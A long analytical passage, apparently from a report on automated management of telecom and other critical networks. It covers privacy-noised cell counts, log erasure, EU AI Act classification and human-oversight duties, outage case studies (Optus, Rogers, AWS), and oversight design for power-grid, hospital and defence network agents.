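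Differential privacy is designed to do this, because a count that reliably distinguished four people from none would reveal a lot about those four. But a limit on lost coverage is meant to protect the same four people. If the energy-saving application received only the noisy count and treated zero as an empty cell, it could switch off the cell that serves them.

Repeated releases weaken the guarantee. Under basic composition, the simplest way of adding up the risk, the values of ε add together, so releasing the count every hour gives a daily total of 24 × 0.1 = 2.4. A person's presence could then make a result up to 11 times as likely, compared with 1.105 times for one release. To keep the daily total at 0.1, the operator would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 340 to each hourly count, which would make even the city cell's figures nearly useless.

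Averaging doesn't avoid this problem. If the operator releases the village's one o'clock count on 30 nights and averages the counts, the noise falls to about 2.6. The operator could then usually tell four users from none, but the total ε for the 30 releases would be 3.

### Keeping the village visible

The best remedy is to make the coverage limit independent of user counts. Whether cell A is the last signal for a home depends on buildings, terrain and transmitters, so the operator can work it out from an address map and measurements by its own engineers. A ban based on that map protects the village whether the network counts four phones or none. The map may still miss a basement, but privacy noise won't make that error worse.

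An operator can add noise only to the counts it gives suppliers and researchers, and let the software that controls the cell use the exact count for a few seconds before discarding it. This works only if the software doesn't log the exact counts. The software's actions can also reveal private information. If a cell serving a remote holiday home stays on only when someone is there, anyone with a radio receiver can tell whether the home is occupied, so a fixed schedule would be more private.

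Some remedies have less obvious drawbacks. The operator could merge the village with a nearby town before releasing the count, but the combined count would hide how many users are in the village. It could use a larger ε for small cells, but this would give the least privacy to the people who are already easiest to identify. Or it could withhold any count below a threshold such as ten, which is safe for coverage only if the application keeps the cell on when a count is missing.

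### Detailed logs and the right to erasure

To explain a failed call, an investigator may need the locations and times of individual phones, so a good decision record can contain data that a customer wants erased. The man in the basement may want the operator to delete the record of where he was that night, but he'll need it if he claims compensation.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs for legal claims or must keep by law. A recent case about church records may suggest how a court would weigh other requests. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptismal register. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin summarises a non-binding opinion by an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who considered that the man could seek erasure unless the Church had compelling grounds to keep the entry. If he succeeded, the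 diocese could keep the date and place as long as they no longer identified him.

That compromise is less useful for a network, where dates and places identify people. An entry showing that a phone disappeared from a four-user cell at 1:07 could point to one household even without a phone number.

The operator can avoid much of the conflict by not identifying individuals in the main log. An entry such as "three phones disappeared from the network after cell A entered sleep mode" is enough to reveal a problem. The phone identities can go in a separate store with stricter access and a short retention period, perhaps 90 days. If someone complains or an emergency call fails, the operator freezes the relevant entries until the investigation ends and deletes the rest on schedule. The period is a compromise, because a person who complains after four months will find only the totals in the main log.

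Tamper-evident logs need an extra step. If each hash depends directly on the full record, deleting a record leaves the auditor unable to recalculate the chain. The operator can instead calculate it in two stages:

cₙ = H(recordₙ, saltₙ)

hₙ = H(cₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The salt is a long random number, different for each record. To erase record 500, the operator deletes the record and its salt but keeps c₅₀₀. The auditor can still check the rest of the chain and see that a record once existed, but not what it contained. Without a salt in the hash, a computer could recover a ten-digit phone number within hours by hashing all ten billion possible values and finding the one that matches.

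Another option is to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. This also makes the entries in old backups of the log unreadable, provided nobody has a copy of the key. Regulators may not always accept this as full erasure, since the encrypted data still exist and someone might break the encryption.

An insider could also abuse erasure to hide a mistake. The operator should log each deletion with its date, its legal reason and the person who approved it, and require a second person's approval if the record concerns an outage. The log can identify each record by number, without naming the customer.

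## Whether the law requires human oversight of network AI

Data protection law can give a customer a human review when software blocks her line, but it probably doesn't help a man who can't call an ambulance because software switched off a cell. Technical papers on network automation often assume that the EU AI Act fills this gap. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. Mobile networks are critical digital infrastructure.
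2. AI that manages a mobile network is a safety component of it.
3. The Act classes safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk.
4. High-risk AI needs human oversight.
5. So AI that manages a mobile network needs human oversight.

The Act classes these safety components as high-risk and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But a mobile network may count as critical only if a government has designated its operator, and most network software probably isn't a safety component.

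### What the Act requires

Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm control in cloud computing centres, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

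Three articles matter most to a control room:

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, usually the developer | The system must automatically log events, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works |
| 14 | Mainly the provider | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | The deployer, usually the network operator | It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

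An operator can also become a provider if it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. An operator that turned a commercial language model into a safety component would therefore take on the developer's duties as well as its own.

The Act offers less to customers. It requires some deployers of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but both provisions exclude critical infrastructure. Even if the application were high-risk, the man in the basement couldn't use that right to find out why cell A was off.

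### When a mobile network counts as critical

The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the EU's 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The list of essential services under that directive includes public electronic communications networks, so a mobile network can qualify as critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, add that an AI system is high-risk under point 2 only if a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system therefore falls outside the rules when an undesignated company uses it. A village whose only mast belongs to a small regional operator might get less protection than a city with four national networks.

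Member states had until July 2026 to identify their critical entities. An operator identified as a critical entity doesn't have to tell its suppliers. The draft suggests the operator can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in the purchase contract, as other companies may also choose to do.

### Safety by purpose and by consequence

Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

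In the part of the draft on regulated products, the European Commission illustrates the difference with software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel isn't a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if a malfunction could cause carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. Software that only schedules the heating doesn't qualify, because a malfunction would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

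The part on critical infrastructure is much narrower. A system there must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, triggering a safe stop or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs staff or optimises performance doesn't count. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples from the draft, places these uses outside the high-risk class:

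- handling trouble tickets
- optimising the network and adapting it to customers' needs
- predicting network load
- answering questions from a technical guide to network maintenance

The page's only example of high-risk AI in digital infrastructure is a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. On this reading, the application that puts cell A to sleep is an optimiser, so the Act doesn't require anyone to oversee it.

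The draft does not closely match the law it interprets. Recital 55 mentions people's health and safety as an alternative to the infrastructure's physical integrity, but the draft repeatedly emphasizes physical integrity. The draft's infrastructure chapter also makes almost no use of the second half of the definition, which covers the consequences of failure.

The narrow reading has a reasonable defence. Nearly all network control software could contribute to a failed emergency call, so a broad consequence test would make almost all of it high-risk, and the words "safety component" would exclude very little. Recital 55 also describes components that the infrastructure can function without, which seems to fit a fire alarm better than the scheduler that divides a base station's airtime.

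The draft is neither settled nor binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) listed it as open for comment until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission appears not to have published an adopted version by autumn.

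The draft also quotes Article 3(14) as it stood in May. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July, includes a recital on the meaning of "safety component", so operators should check the current wording before classifying their systems.

### Three systems near the boundary

The table assumes that a member state has designated each system's operator as critical.

| System | Safety component by purpose? | Safety component by consequence? | Likely result under the draft |
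|---|---|---|---|
| Load predictor for mobile cells | No, it forecasts demand | Usually not, since a bad forecast mostly slows service | Not high-risk |
| Application that can remove an area's last emergency coverage | No, it saves electricity | Arguably, since a wrong decision can block a call for help | Probably not high-risk, but open to challenge |
| Power-grid anomaly detector that supports shutdown decisions | Yes, it detects dangerous conditions | Yes, if a missed warning could lead to injury or damage | High-risk |

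**The load predictor** is the easiest of the three to classify because the draft names it. Its classification could change if an operator connected it to other software. The draft treats several AI systems as one if they jointly influence a decision for a high-risk purpose, and it explicitly includes agents that work together. A supplier therefore couldn't keep a controller out of the high-risk class by selling its forecaster and switch separately.

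**The application that can remove emergency coverage** is much harder to classify. It resembles the gas appliance software because its purpose is efficiency but its mistakes can endanger people. The draft counts incorrect outputs as malfunctions, and its examples of endangerment include preventing "a protective response", which fairly describes a failed emergency call. The draft also gives the example of a traffic-light controller, which it classifies as high-risk partly because a malfunction could delay ambulances.

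However, the traffic-light controller can also cause collisions, while a sleeping cell damages nothing. The application didn't cause the medical emergency of the man in the basement. The draft also excludes a traffic-flow analysis system that "may affect the availability of services" but isn't inherently responsible for harm. A regulator following the draft would probably exclude the energy-saving application too. But the wording of Article 3(14) gives a court good grounds to disagree, especially if the operator knew that the application could switch off the last cell.

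The operator's design could affect whether the energy-saving application counts as a safety component, because it matters under the draft whether an independent backup would prevent the harm. A separate ban on removing the last emergency coverage would be such a backup, and would weaken the case for treating the application as a safety component.

The software that enforces the ban would then have the protective role. If it applies a fixed rule to a map, it may not be an AI system under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. If it uses a learned model to predict coverage, it is more likely to count as a safety component than the optimiser it restrains. An operator could then face more regulation for adding an AI safeguard than for having none, which is another reason to prefer a fixed rule.

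The draft lists grid anomaly detectors among both its high-risk and its excluded examples. The high-risk examples include anomaly detection that supports decisions about "power load distribution, grid stability, or shutdown procedures". One excluded detector produces findings that help to improve future operation, and another warns the control centre of a possible outage so that staff can switch loads. The Commission excludes the outage detector because it is one precaution among several and doesn't act on its own.

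These systems could contain the same model but differ in their intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. The European Commission warns in the draft's general chapter that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't help a provider whose marketing promotes them. A supplier that sells its detector as support for shutdown decisions should expect the high-risk duties to apply.

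The draft is also clear that adding human approval doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a person in the loop changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. It is therefore odd that the draft excludes one grid detector from the class partly because a human operator checks the anomalies it finds. The examples make more sense if the classification depends on whether the grid's safety relies on the detector, regardless of who makes the final decision.

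Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. McCann FitzGerald expect this to help few infrastructure operators, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than that.

A separate part of the Act covers AI in regulated products, including radio equipment, but only if the product requires an outside conformity assessment or an equivalent procedure. According to the draft, manufacturers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves, so this part of the Act probably won't bring many base stations into the high-risk class on safety grounds.

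### What Article 14 requires where it applies

Suppose a network application is high-risk after all. Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
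- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state

Some people read this as requiring a person to approve each action. Their strongest support is the word "effectively". An engineer who can wake cell A only after an emergency call has failed can reverse the command too late to prevent the harm. The article also refers to deciding against the system's output "in any particular situation", which seems to require attention to individual cases.

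The other reading is that people must be able to understand, override and stop the system, but don't have to approve each action. The list doesn't include approval. A later paragraph of Article 14 does require it, but only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. If the article already required approval of every action, that paragraph would only need to add the second person. Article 14 also ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which suggests that some systems need more oversight than others.

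The second reading is more convincing as a general rule, but proportionality can make it demanding. For an xApp that steers phones several times a second, a provider could offer clear limits, alerts and a way to switch off the whole application. For a decision that might remove a village's last signal, stopping the system afterwards would often be too late, so effective oversight would require either prior approval or a ban. The grid detector only advises, so its users need enough evidence and time to reject a recommendation to shut down.

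Policy-level oversight alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, however well it worked in practice. People who set goals and limits but can't see what the application is doing or stop it lack two of the abilities the article lists.

No court has tested either reading of Article 14 for these systems, because the duties for such systems haven't taken effect. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk AI. Technical standards will also help, since a system that meets an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had been published, on quality management. The others, including any on oversight, were still in development.

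### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus moved the date by which operators must comply for the systems in Annex III, originally 2 August 2026. Many articles still give the old date. The Omnibus's official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

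| Part of the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Most general provisions | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

It's easy to see how the old date survives. The Commission's draft gives it first and mentions the postponement only in the next sentence.

Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. McCann FitzGerald write that high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but that those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The draft still gives August 2026 as the cut-off for this exemption, so an operator that plans to rely on it should check the amended Article 111. The operator should also ask its lawyers whether retraining counts as a significant change, because a network model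 may need retraining several times a year.

### Security and emergency-call law

Other EU laws bind operators whether or not their software is high-risk, or even AI. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers public communications networks of every size. Operators must manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, and their senior management must approve the measures and oversee them. After a significant incident, an operator has to send:

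1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report, normally within a month of the notification

An agent that accidentally took down a city's mobile service could trigger these deadlines, but one household losing its signal for a night probably wouldn't, because the directive covers severe disruption or considerable damage.

The European Electronic Communications Code deals with emergency calls more directly. Under the national laws that implement it, people can call the emergency number 112 free of charge, and providers of voice services must take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services. This duty limits the energy-saving application more immediately than the AI Act does, and the operator can't excuse a preventable failure by showing that its software was only an optimiser.

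The Code doesn't guarantee a signal everywhere, though. The operator's radio licence often sets the minimum coverage, which may be a percentage of the population. In a country of ten million, an operator that must cover 99% of people and currently covers 99.5% could switch off the only masts serving 50,000 people and still meet its target, although it might breach the emergency-call rules.

None of these laws generally requires a person to approve a network change. They make the operator responsible for security and access to emergency services, and let the operator decide where people are needed.

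### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law that took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to manage its risks, protect users, keep records and arrange human supervision. The government has said it will wait at least a year before imposing fines.

The Korean law's list of high-impact areas includes energy supply and drinking water but not telecommunications, though the government can add areas by decree. To count as high-impact, a system must also be able to significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. The grid detector could therefore already need human supervision in South Korea, whereas the EU's duties don't begin until December 2027. The load predictor and the energy-saving application probably fall outside the list. The Korean law and the Commission's draft would classify these three systems in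 much the same way.

The United Kingdom has no comparable AI law and relies on its telecom rules. Operators must by law reduce the risk of "security compromises", which include anything that compromises a network's availability or performance. The regulator, Ofcom, also requires providers to take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services.

Ofcom can enforce that requirement with large fines. In June 2023, a fault in BT's emergency call system disrupted the service for more than ten hours, and nearly 14,000 call attempts failed. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million the following year. An error in a file on a server caused the fault, not an AI decision. Human involvement didn't prevent a longer outage, because staff failed in their first attempt to switch to the backup system. The instructions were poorly documented, and the team didn't know the procedure well.

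## Emergency, power-grid, hospital and defence networks

BT's staff had a backup system and permission to use it, but their first attempt to switch to it failed. In some networks people have only seconds to step in, and in others they lose contact with the equipment they are supposed to control. The table shows one automated decision from each of four kinds of network, with rough estimates of the times.

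| Network | Automated decision | Who suffers if it is wrong | Time to intervene | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Take a gateway out of service for maintenance | People whose calls no longer connect | Minutes, in a cardiac arrest | Keep it in service until a test call succeeds by another route |
| Power grid | Disconnect districts when supply falls short | People who need electricity for heating or medical equipment | Seconds in a sudden failure, longer if staff can see the shortage coming | Disconnect a share chosen in advance, and take turns |
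| Hospital | Cut off a device that may carry a virus | The patient attached to it | Minutes or less | Restrict its connections but keep its alarms working |
| Defence | Choose which messages go first over a damaged link | Civilians and soldiers | Seconds to minutes, possibly with no contact | Keep carrying messages in an order that people approved |

Leaving everything switched on is a good default for the emergency gateway, but it could black out a whole country's power grid.

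### Optus: emergency calls with no second route

Early on 18 September 2025, Nokia's engineers were upgrading firewalls, which filter network traffic, for the Australian operator Optus. After fifteen of the eighteen upgrades had gone well, an engineer isolated the sixteenth firewall for its upgrade although nobody had redirected its traffic, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a critical commentary on the independent review that Kerry Schott led for Optus. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not calls to 000, Australia's emergency number, and about 75% of emergency calls in the affected areas failed for almost 14 hours.

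Optus says 455 customers could not reach Triple Zero during the outage. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) links two deaths to the outage, down from four in early reports. People chose and carried out the procedure, and the published accounts do not mention AI.

Optus did not know what was wrong for most of the 14-hour outage. According to the company's own timeline, reported in Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage*, the first emergency call failed at 12:18 am, a minute after work on the upgrade began. Optus and Nokia both received alerts, but Nokia's engineers thought theirs were a side effect of the upgrade. Customers began complaining at 10:13 am, and the South Australian ambulance service called at 1:15 pm. Emergency calls worked again 76 minutes later.

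Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so a regional failure didn't stand out. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra, which answers 000 calls, saw nothing unusual either. When Optus asked Nokia which calls had failed, Nokia's data showed none, because the calls had never reached the part of the network that keeps those records.

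A phone should try another operator's network if its own can't carry an emergency call, but in the Optus outage, phones on only 66 of the 605 numbers involved did so. The switch took 40 to 60 seconds, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, and a frightened caller may well hang up sooner. To help one phone model retry after failed emergency calls, Optus had also reduced the time an emergency call keeps trying to connect, from 600 seconds to 10. Surfing Complexity counts this change as a contributor to the outage.

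Another round of approval probably wouldn't have helped, since three engineers had reviewed the procedure and none noticed the missing step. A criticality score could also have failed, because the equipment inventory listed the firewall as low-risk and any score based on that entry would have been low.

Test calls would have been much more useful. Software could have placed an emergency call from each region every five minutes, ended it at the point where Telstra takes over, and restored the firewall if a call failed. Nokia needed eight minutes to undo its changes, so the outage might have lasted about a quarter of an hour. The tests would have needed several phone models, because phones differ in how they handle a failed call.

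The engineer isolated the firewall as a precaution, although the equipment had stayed in service during the six previous upgrades of that type. Schott's review blames a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers followed the approved procedure exactly, and that the review never establishes why Nokia chose that procedure. The objection is sound, because better discipline would only make people follow a faulty procedure more closely.

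RNZ (2025) reports that the review also found Optus had given Nokia incorrect instructions. The regulator has sued only Optus, whatever the two companies agree between themselves. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 each, or about A$251 million in total. The case is still before the court.

### Rogers: repair staff who couldn't reach the network

On 8 July 2022, staff at the Canadian operator Rogers deleted a filter while tidying up the configuration of some routers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator, explains that the filter had limited the routing information (directions for sending traffic) that reached the core of the network. Without it, a flood of this information crashed the core routers within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost phone and internet services,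 and the outage lasted 26 hours.

Rogers' engineers normally reached the equipment remotely through the same core network, and their own phones and internet connections depended on it too. The company had to send people to remote sites, with SIM cards from other operators so that they could talk to each other. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, partly because Rogers had made several changes that night and the engineers first looked in the wrong place.

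People made the change that brought down Rogers' network, and Xona Partners mention no AI in it, but an algorithm reduced the scrutiny it received. Rogers had rated its seven-phase upgrade as high risk. The algorithm took earlier successes into account, and by the sixth phase the rating had fallen to low, so staff didn't need senior approval or a laboratory test.

Five successes are weak evidence even when the changes are alike. If each phase had a 20% chance of causing an outage, all five would still succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The phases also differed, so success in one was little reason to expect success in the next. The same problem affects NGMN's proposal to give agents more freedom as their records improve. An agent that has put 10,000 cells to sleep safely hasn't shown that it can edit a routing filter, so an operator should grant freedom separately for each type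 of action.

An overload limit on the core routers would have prevented the crash, and a realistic laboratory test might have revealed the danger. Engineers couldn't connect to anything, so a stop button would have been useless to them. Separate access for repair staff would have shortened the outage but not prevented it.

Some routers offer automatic rollback, which restores the old settings unless an engineer confirms a change within a set time. This works even when nobody can reach the router, which is what Rogers needed. But the engineer may confirm too early, and Xona Partners consider it unclear whether rollback would have helped on the routers where the fault began.

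Rogers' masts kept transmitting while the core was down, so many phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't complete their emergency calls when they might otherwise have moved to a competitor's. A ban on switching off the last emergency cell could make this worse if it treats every transmitting cell as a working one. The software should count a cell as emergency coverage only if a test call gets through. If the calls keep failing and another operator covers the area, it may be safest for the cell to switch itself off.

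Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup links from other operators. According to CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), the company has confirmed that it has carried out all the recommended measures. A separate management network is useful only if it has its own cables, power supply and login system, and if staff practise using it. It also gives attackers a second way in, so it needs protection at least as strong as the main network's.

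### Amazon Web Services: a check that went out of date

The third failure began in automation that worked without human approval. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Computers find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into network addresses. One program plans DynamoDB's DNS records, and three copies of another apply the plans.

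Late on 19 October 2025, two of the copies conflicted. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence, which is easier to follow with invented plan numbers:

1. The first copy checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use. It is, so the copy starts to apply it, but meets unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the second copy applies the much newer plan 150.
3. The first copy finally reaches the database's record and replaces plan 150 with plan 100, without repeating its check.
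4. The second copy deletes old plans, including plan 100. The database's record is now empty.

The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it by hand. The database was unreachable for nearly three hours, and other services were affected for about 14 and a half hours in total. Some callers to companies that ran their call centres on AWS heard busy tones or couldn't connect. AWS describes ordinary automation and doesn't mention AI.

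The records change too often for human approval to have been useful. Testing might easily have missed the fault too, because it depended on rare timing. The copies were independent for reliability, and that independence made the conflict possible.

A runtime check had passed, but its result was out of date by the time the software acted on it. Repeating the check at the moment of writing would have stopped the old plan. Hard constraints against deleting a plan in use and publishing an empty record would also have helped. An application that puts cells to sleep needs the same protection. If it confirms at one o'clock that cell B is working and sends the command to put cell A to sleep ten minutes later, cell B may have failed in between.

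Later that morning, another automatic safeguard added to the damage when health checks wrongly marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic response. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one of its traffic distributors can remove in this way, much as a nightly budget would limit the number of sleeping cells.

### Power grids and the order of disconnection

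Rogers' customers included hospitals and energy utilities, so a telecom failure can disrupt medical care and power supply. A power failure can also disrupt telecoms, because phone masts need electricity and their batteries may last only a few hours.

A power grid has to produce as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. If a large power station fails, the grid's generators slow down, and the frequency of the supply falls. At first, the frequency f falls at this rate:

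rate of fall = ΔP × f / (2 × E)

ΔP is the lost power, and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators. Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 150 gigawatt-seconds and loses 1.5 gigawatts. The frequency falls by 1.5 × 50 / 300, or 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 48.8 Hz in under five seconds. At that frequency, relays in Great Britain start to disconnect customers automatically.

On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and the loss of two large generators, fixed relays automatically disconnected parts of Britain's electricity network. According to the energy regulator Ofgem, about a million customers lost power, and the network companies reconnected them all within 45 minutes. The relays, which did not need AI, acted too quickly for anyone to approve the disconnection. People had made that decision years earlier, when they set the threshold that triggered the relays and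 chose which districts would lose power.

An agent that advises a control room might predict at four in the afternoon that there will be a power shortage at six, and recommend which districts to disconnect. The engineer has time to ask whether a hospital's generator is out for repair, and if she rejects the advice, the existing plan still applies. She has less control when the warning comes late. Federal investigators reported that in Texas in February 2021, the grid's frequency stayed below a critical level for more than four minutes, and that many power stations would have shut down after nine minutes. Staff ordered the disconnections themselves but had no time to compare neighbourhoods.

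The advisory agent and the relay also have different defaults when information is missing. If the advisory agent's data look wrong, it should report the problem and recommend nothing. It makes sense for the relay to act on a reliable local measurement of frequency, even if its connection to the control room has failed. Waiting for better data could let the whole grid fail, while acting needlessly cuts off some customers for perhaps an hour.

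Who goes first is a question of fairness as much as engineering. Suppose ten districts use 100 megawatts each, and the grid is 200 megawatts short for ten hours:

| Rule | Hours without power |
|---|---|
| All ten districts take turns | 2 hours each |
| Four districts with critical sites are exempt, and six take turns | 3 hours 20 minutes each for the six |
| The same two districts stay off | 10 hours each for the two |

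Each rule withholds the same 2,000 megawatt-hours. An optimiser that minimises lost business revenue would probably choose the third rule and pick the two poorest districts. Someone at home on a ventilator with a four-hour battery could survive the first two rules but might not survive the third. A limit on consecutive hours without power should therefore be a hard constraint. The operator should also keep a list of people with such equipment, though some won't have registered.

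Exempting hospitals from power cuts also protects everyone else on the same power line. Exemptions can still miss essential sites. In Texas, investigators found that utilities had cut power to gas facilities that supplied power stations, because nobody had listed the gas facilities as critical. The shortage was also so large that some utilities couldn't rotate the outages. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days.

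*Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo et al., 2021) used satellite images of night-time lights to identify which areas lost power. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as predominantly white ones. The locations of power lines exempt from disconnection may explain part of the gap, and the finding doesn't prove that anyone selected those areas deliberately. But it gives grid operators a reason to test their disconnection lists for such patterns before the next shortage.

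### Hospitals, where stopping can be the dangerous choice

Suppose a security agent on a hospital network notices unusual traffic from a heart monitor. The monitor may carry a virus, so the agent could disconnect it. The monitor would still sound its alarm at the bedside, but the alarm would no longer reach the nurses' station, and a nurse who visits every half hour might come too late.

Leaving the monitor fully connected is also risky, because a virus could spread to other devices on the ward. A better option is for the agent to block all the monitor's traffic except alarms and readings sent to the nurses' station, and ask staff to bring a replacement. Once the new monitor is attached to the patient, the agent can disconnect the old one without harming anyone.

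The 2017 WannaCry attack gives some idea of the harm precautionary shutdowns can do. The UK's National Audit Office found that it disrupted about 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. More than half of the disrupted trusts were not infected, and some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. The precaution may have been sensible given what they knew, but patients lost appointments because of it. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied attacks that locked US hospitals out of their systems. They estimate that deaths among older patients already in hospital rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. A planned shutdown should do less harm than a criminal attack, though staff would lose many of the same tools.

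If staff switch off an agent that manages the whole hospital network, the devices it has blocked stay blocked, just as sleeping cells stay asleep. The stop control should therefore load a fixed configuration that clinical staff have tested in advance. That fallback mode has to preserve at least:

- bedside alarms, and a way for them to reach a nurse
- the settings of pumps and ventilators, which should keep running without the network
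- calls to the resuscitation team
- a recent copy of each patient's medicines and allergies
- a clear sign on every affected screen that its data may be out of date

The last item is easy to forget. A screen that shows a normal heart rhythm from ten minutes ago is more dangerous than a blank one, because staff will check the patient if the screen is blank.

Nurses should also be able to reconnect a device in an emergency. The system should log who did it and alert the security staff. An attacker could misuse this override, but without it a patient could die waiting for a technician at night.

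### Defence networks when the supervisor is out of reach

A military unit can lose its link to headquarters when an enemy jams the signal or a hill blocks it. It may also stop transmitting on purpose, since radio signals reveal its position. Oversight that depends on a live connection is therefore likely to fail during battle.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The original 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if they lost contact. Holding fire is usually a good default for a weapon, though it could leave soldiers under attack without support. A communications network that stopped working whenever it lost contact with its supervisor would also leave those soldiers without help.

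Commanders need to decide in advance what a network agent may do alone. It could reasonably reroute messages, change frequencies and reduce video quality. It shouldn't raise its transmission power above a set limit, because the signal could draw fire on the unit. It also shouldn't exclude a friendly unit from the network or change who may give orders. Its authority to act alone should expire after a few hours, or when the unit leaves an agreed area, and the agent should then keep running under fixed rules.

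For decades, US military telephone networks have let a higher-ranked call automatically cut off a lower-ranked one when lines are full. Ranks run from "routine" to "flash override", and the caller chooses the rank within limits set by superiors. An agent that reranks messages by their content or past traffic takes over part of that judgement.

An agent that ranks messages can affect the use of force even if it never selects a target. Suppose jamming has reduced a link to 0.5 Mb/s, and 30 megabits of drone video and reports are waiting to be sent. An observer sends a warning that a bus has entered the target area, but the agent ranks it as routine. The warning waits 60 seconds while the earlier data is sent, and an officer who hasn't received it fires after 45 seconds.

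The officer still decided to fire, but the agent determined what she knew at the time. A learned controller could easily make this mistake, because warnings that stop an attack and failed emergency calls are both rare in past traffic. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, which they can do only if the information reaches them.

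Giving such warnings the highest rank barely delays other traffic, because a 2,000-bit text message takes four milliseconds to send over the damaged link. The difficulty is authentication, because an enemy who could forge warnings could halt every attack. The network should therefore verify the sender, and commanders should decide beforehand how to handle a warning that it can't verify.

### Time, reversibility and the chance to complain

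Human intervention can prevent a harm only if all its steps fit into the time available:

time to detect + time to reach the system + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Different terms of the inequality were the problem in different networks. Optus took 13 hours just to detect its failure, so faster decisions would have made little difference. Rogers knew at once that something was wrong but needed hours to reach its equipment. If a grid can collapse in five seconds, no improvement in staffing would satisfy the inequality. An operator should measure each term in a drill and spend its money on shortening the longest one.

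Failure of the inequality matters more when the harm can't be reversed. A grid operator can reconnect a district, and most residents will have lost little more than heating for an evening. After a missed emergency call or a missile strike, a late intervention can only reduce the number of further victims, so a hard constraint or prior approval is justified even if it has considerable drawbacks. The choice between the two should depend partly on whether a supervisor is available. Prior approval works in a staffed control room, but a unit whose communications are jammed needs constraints it can apply on its own.

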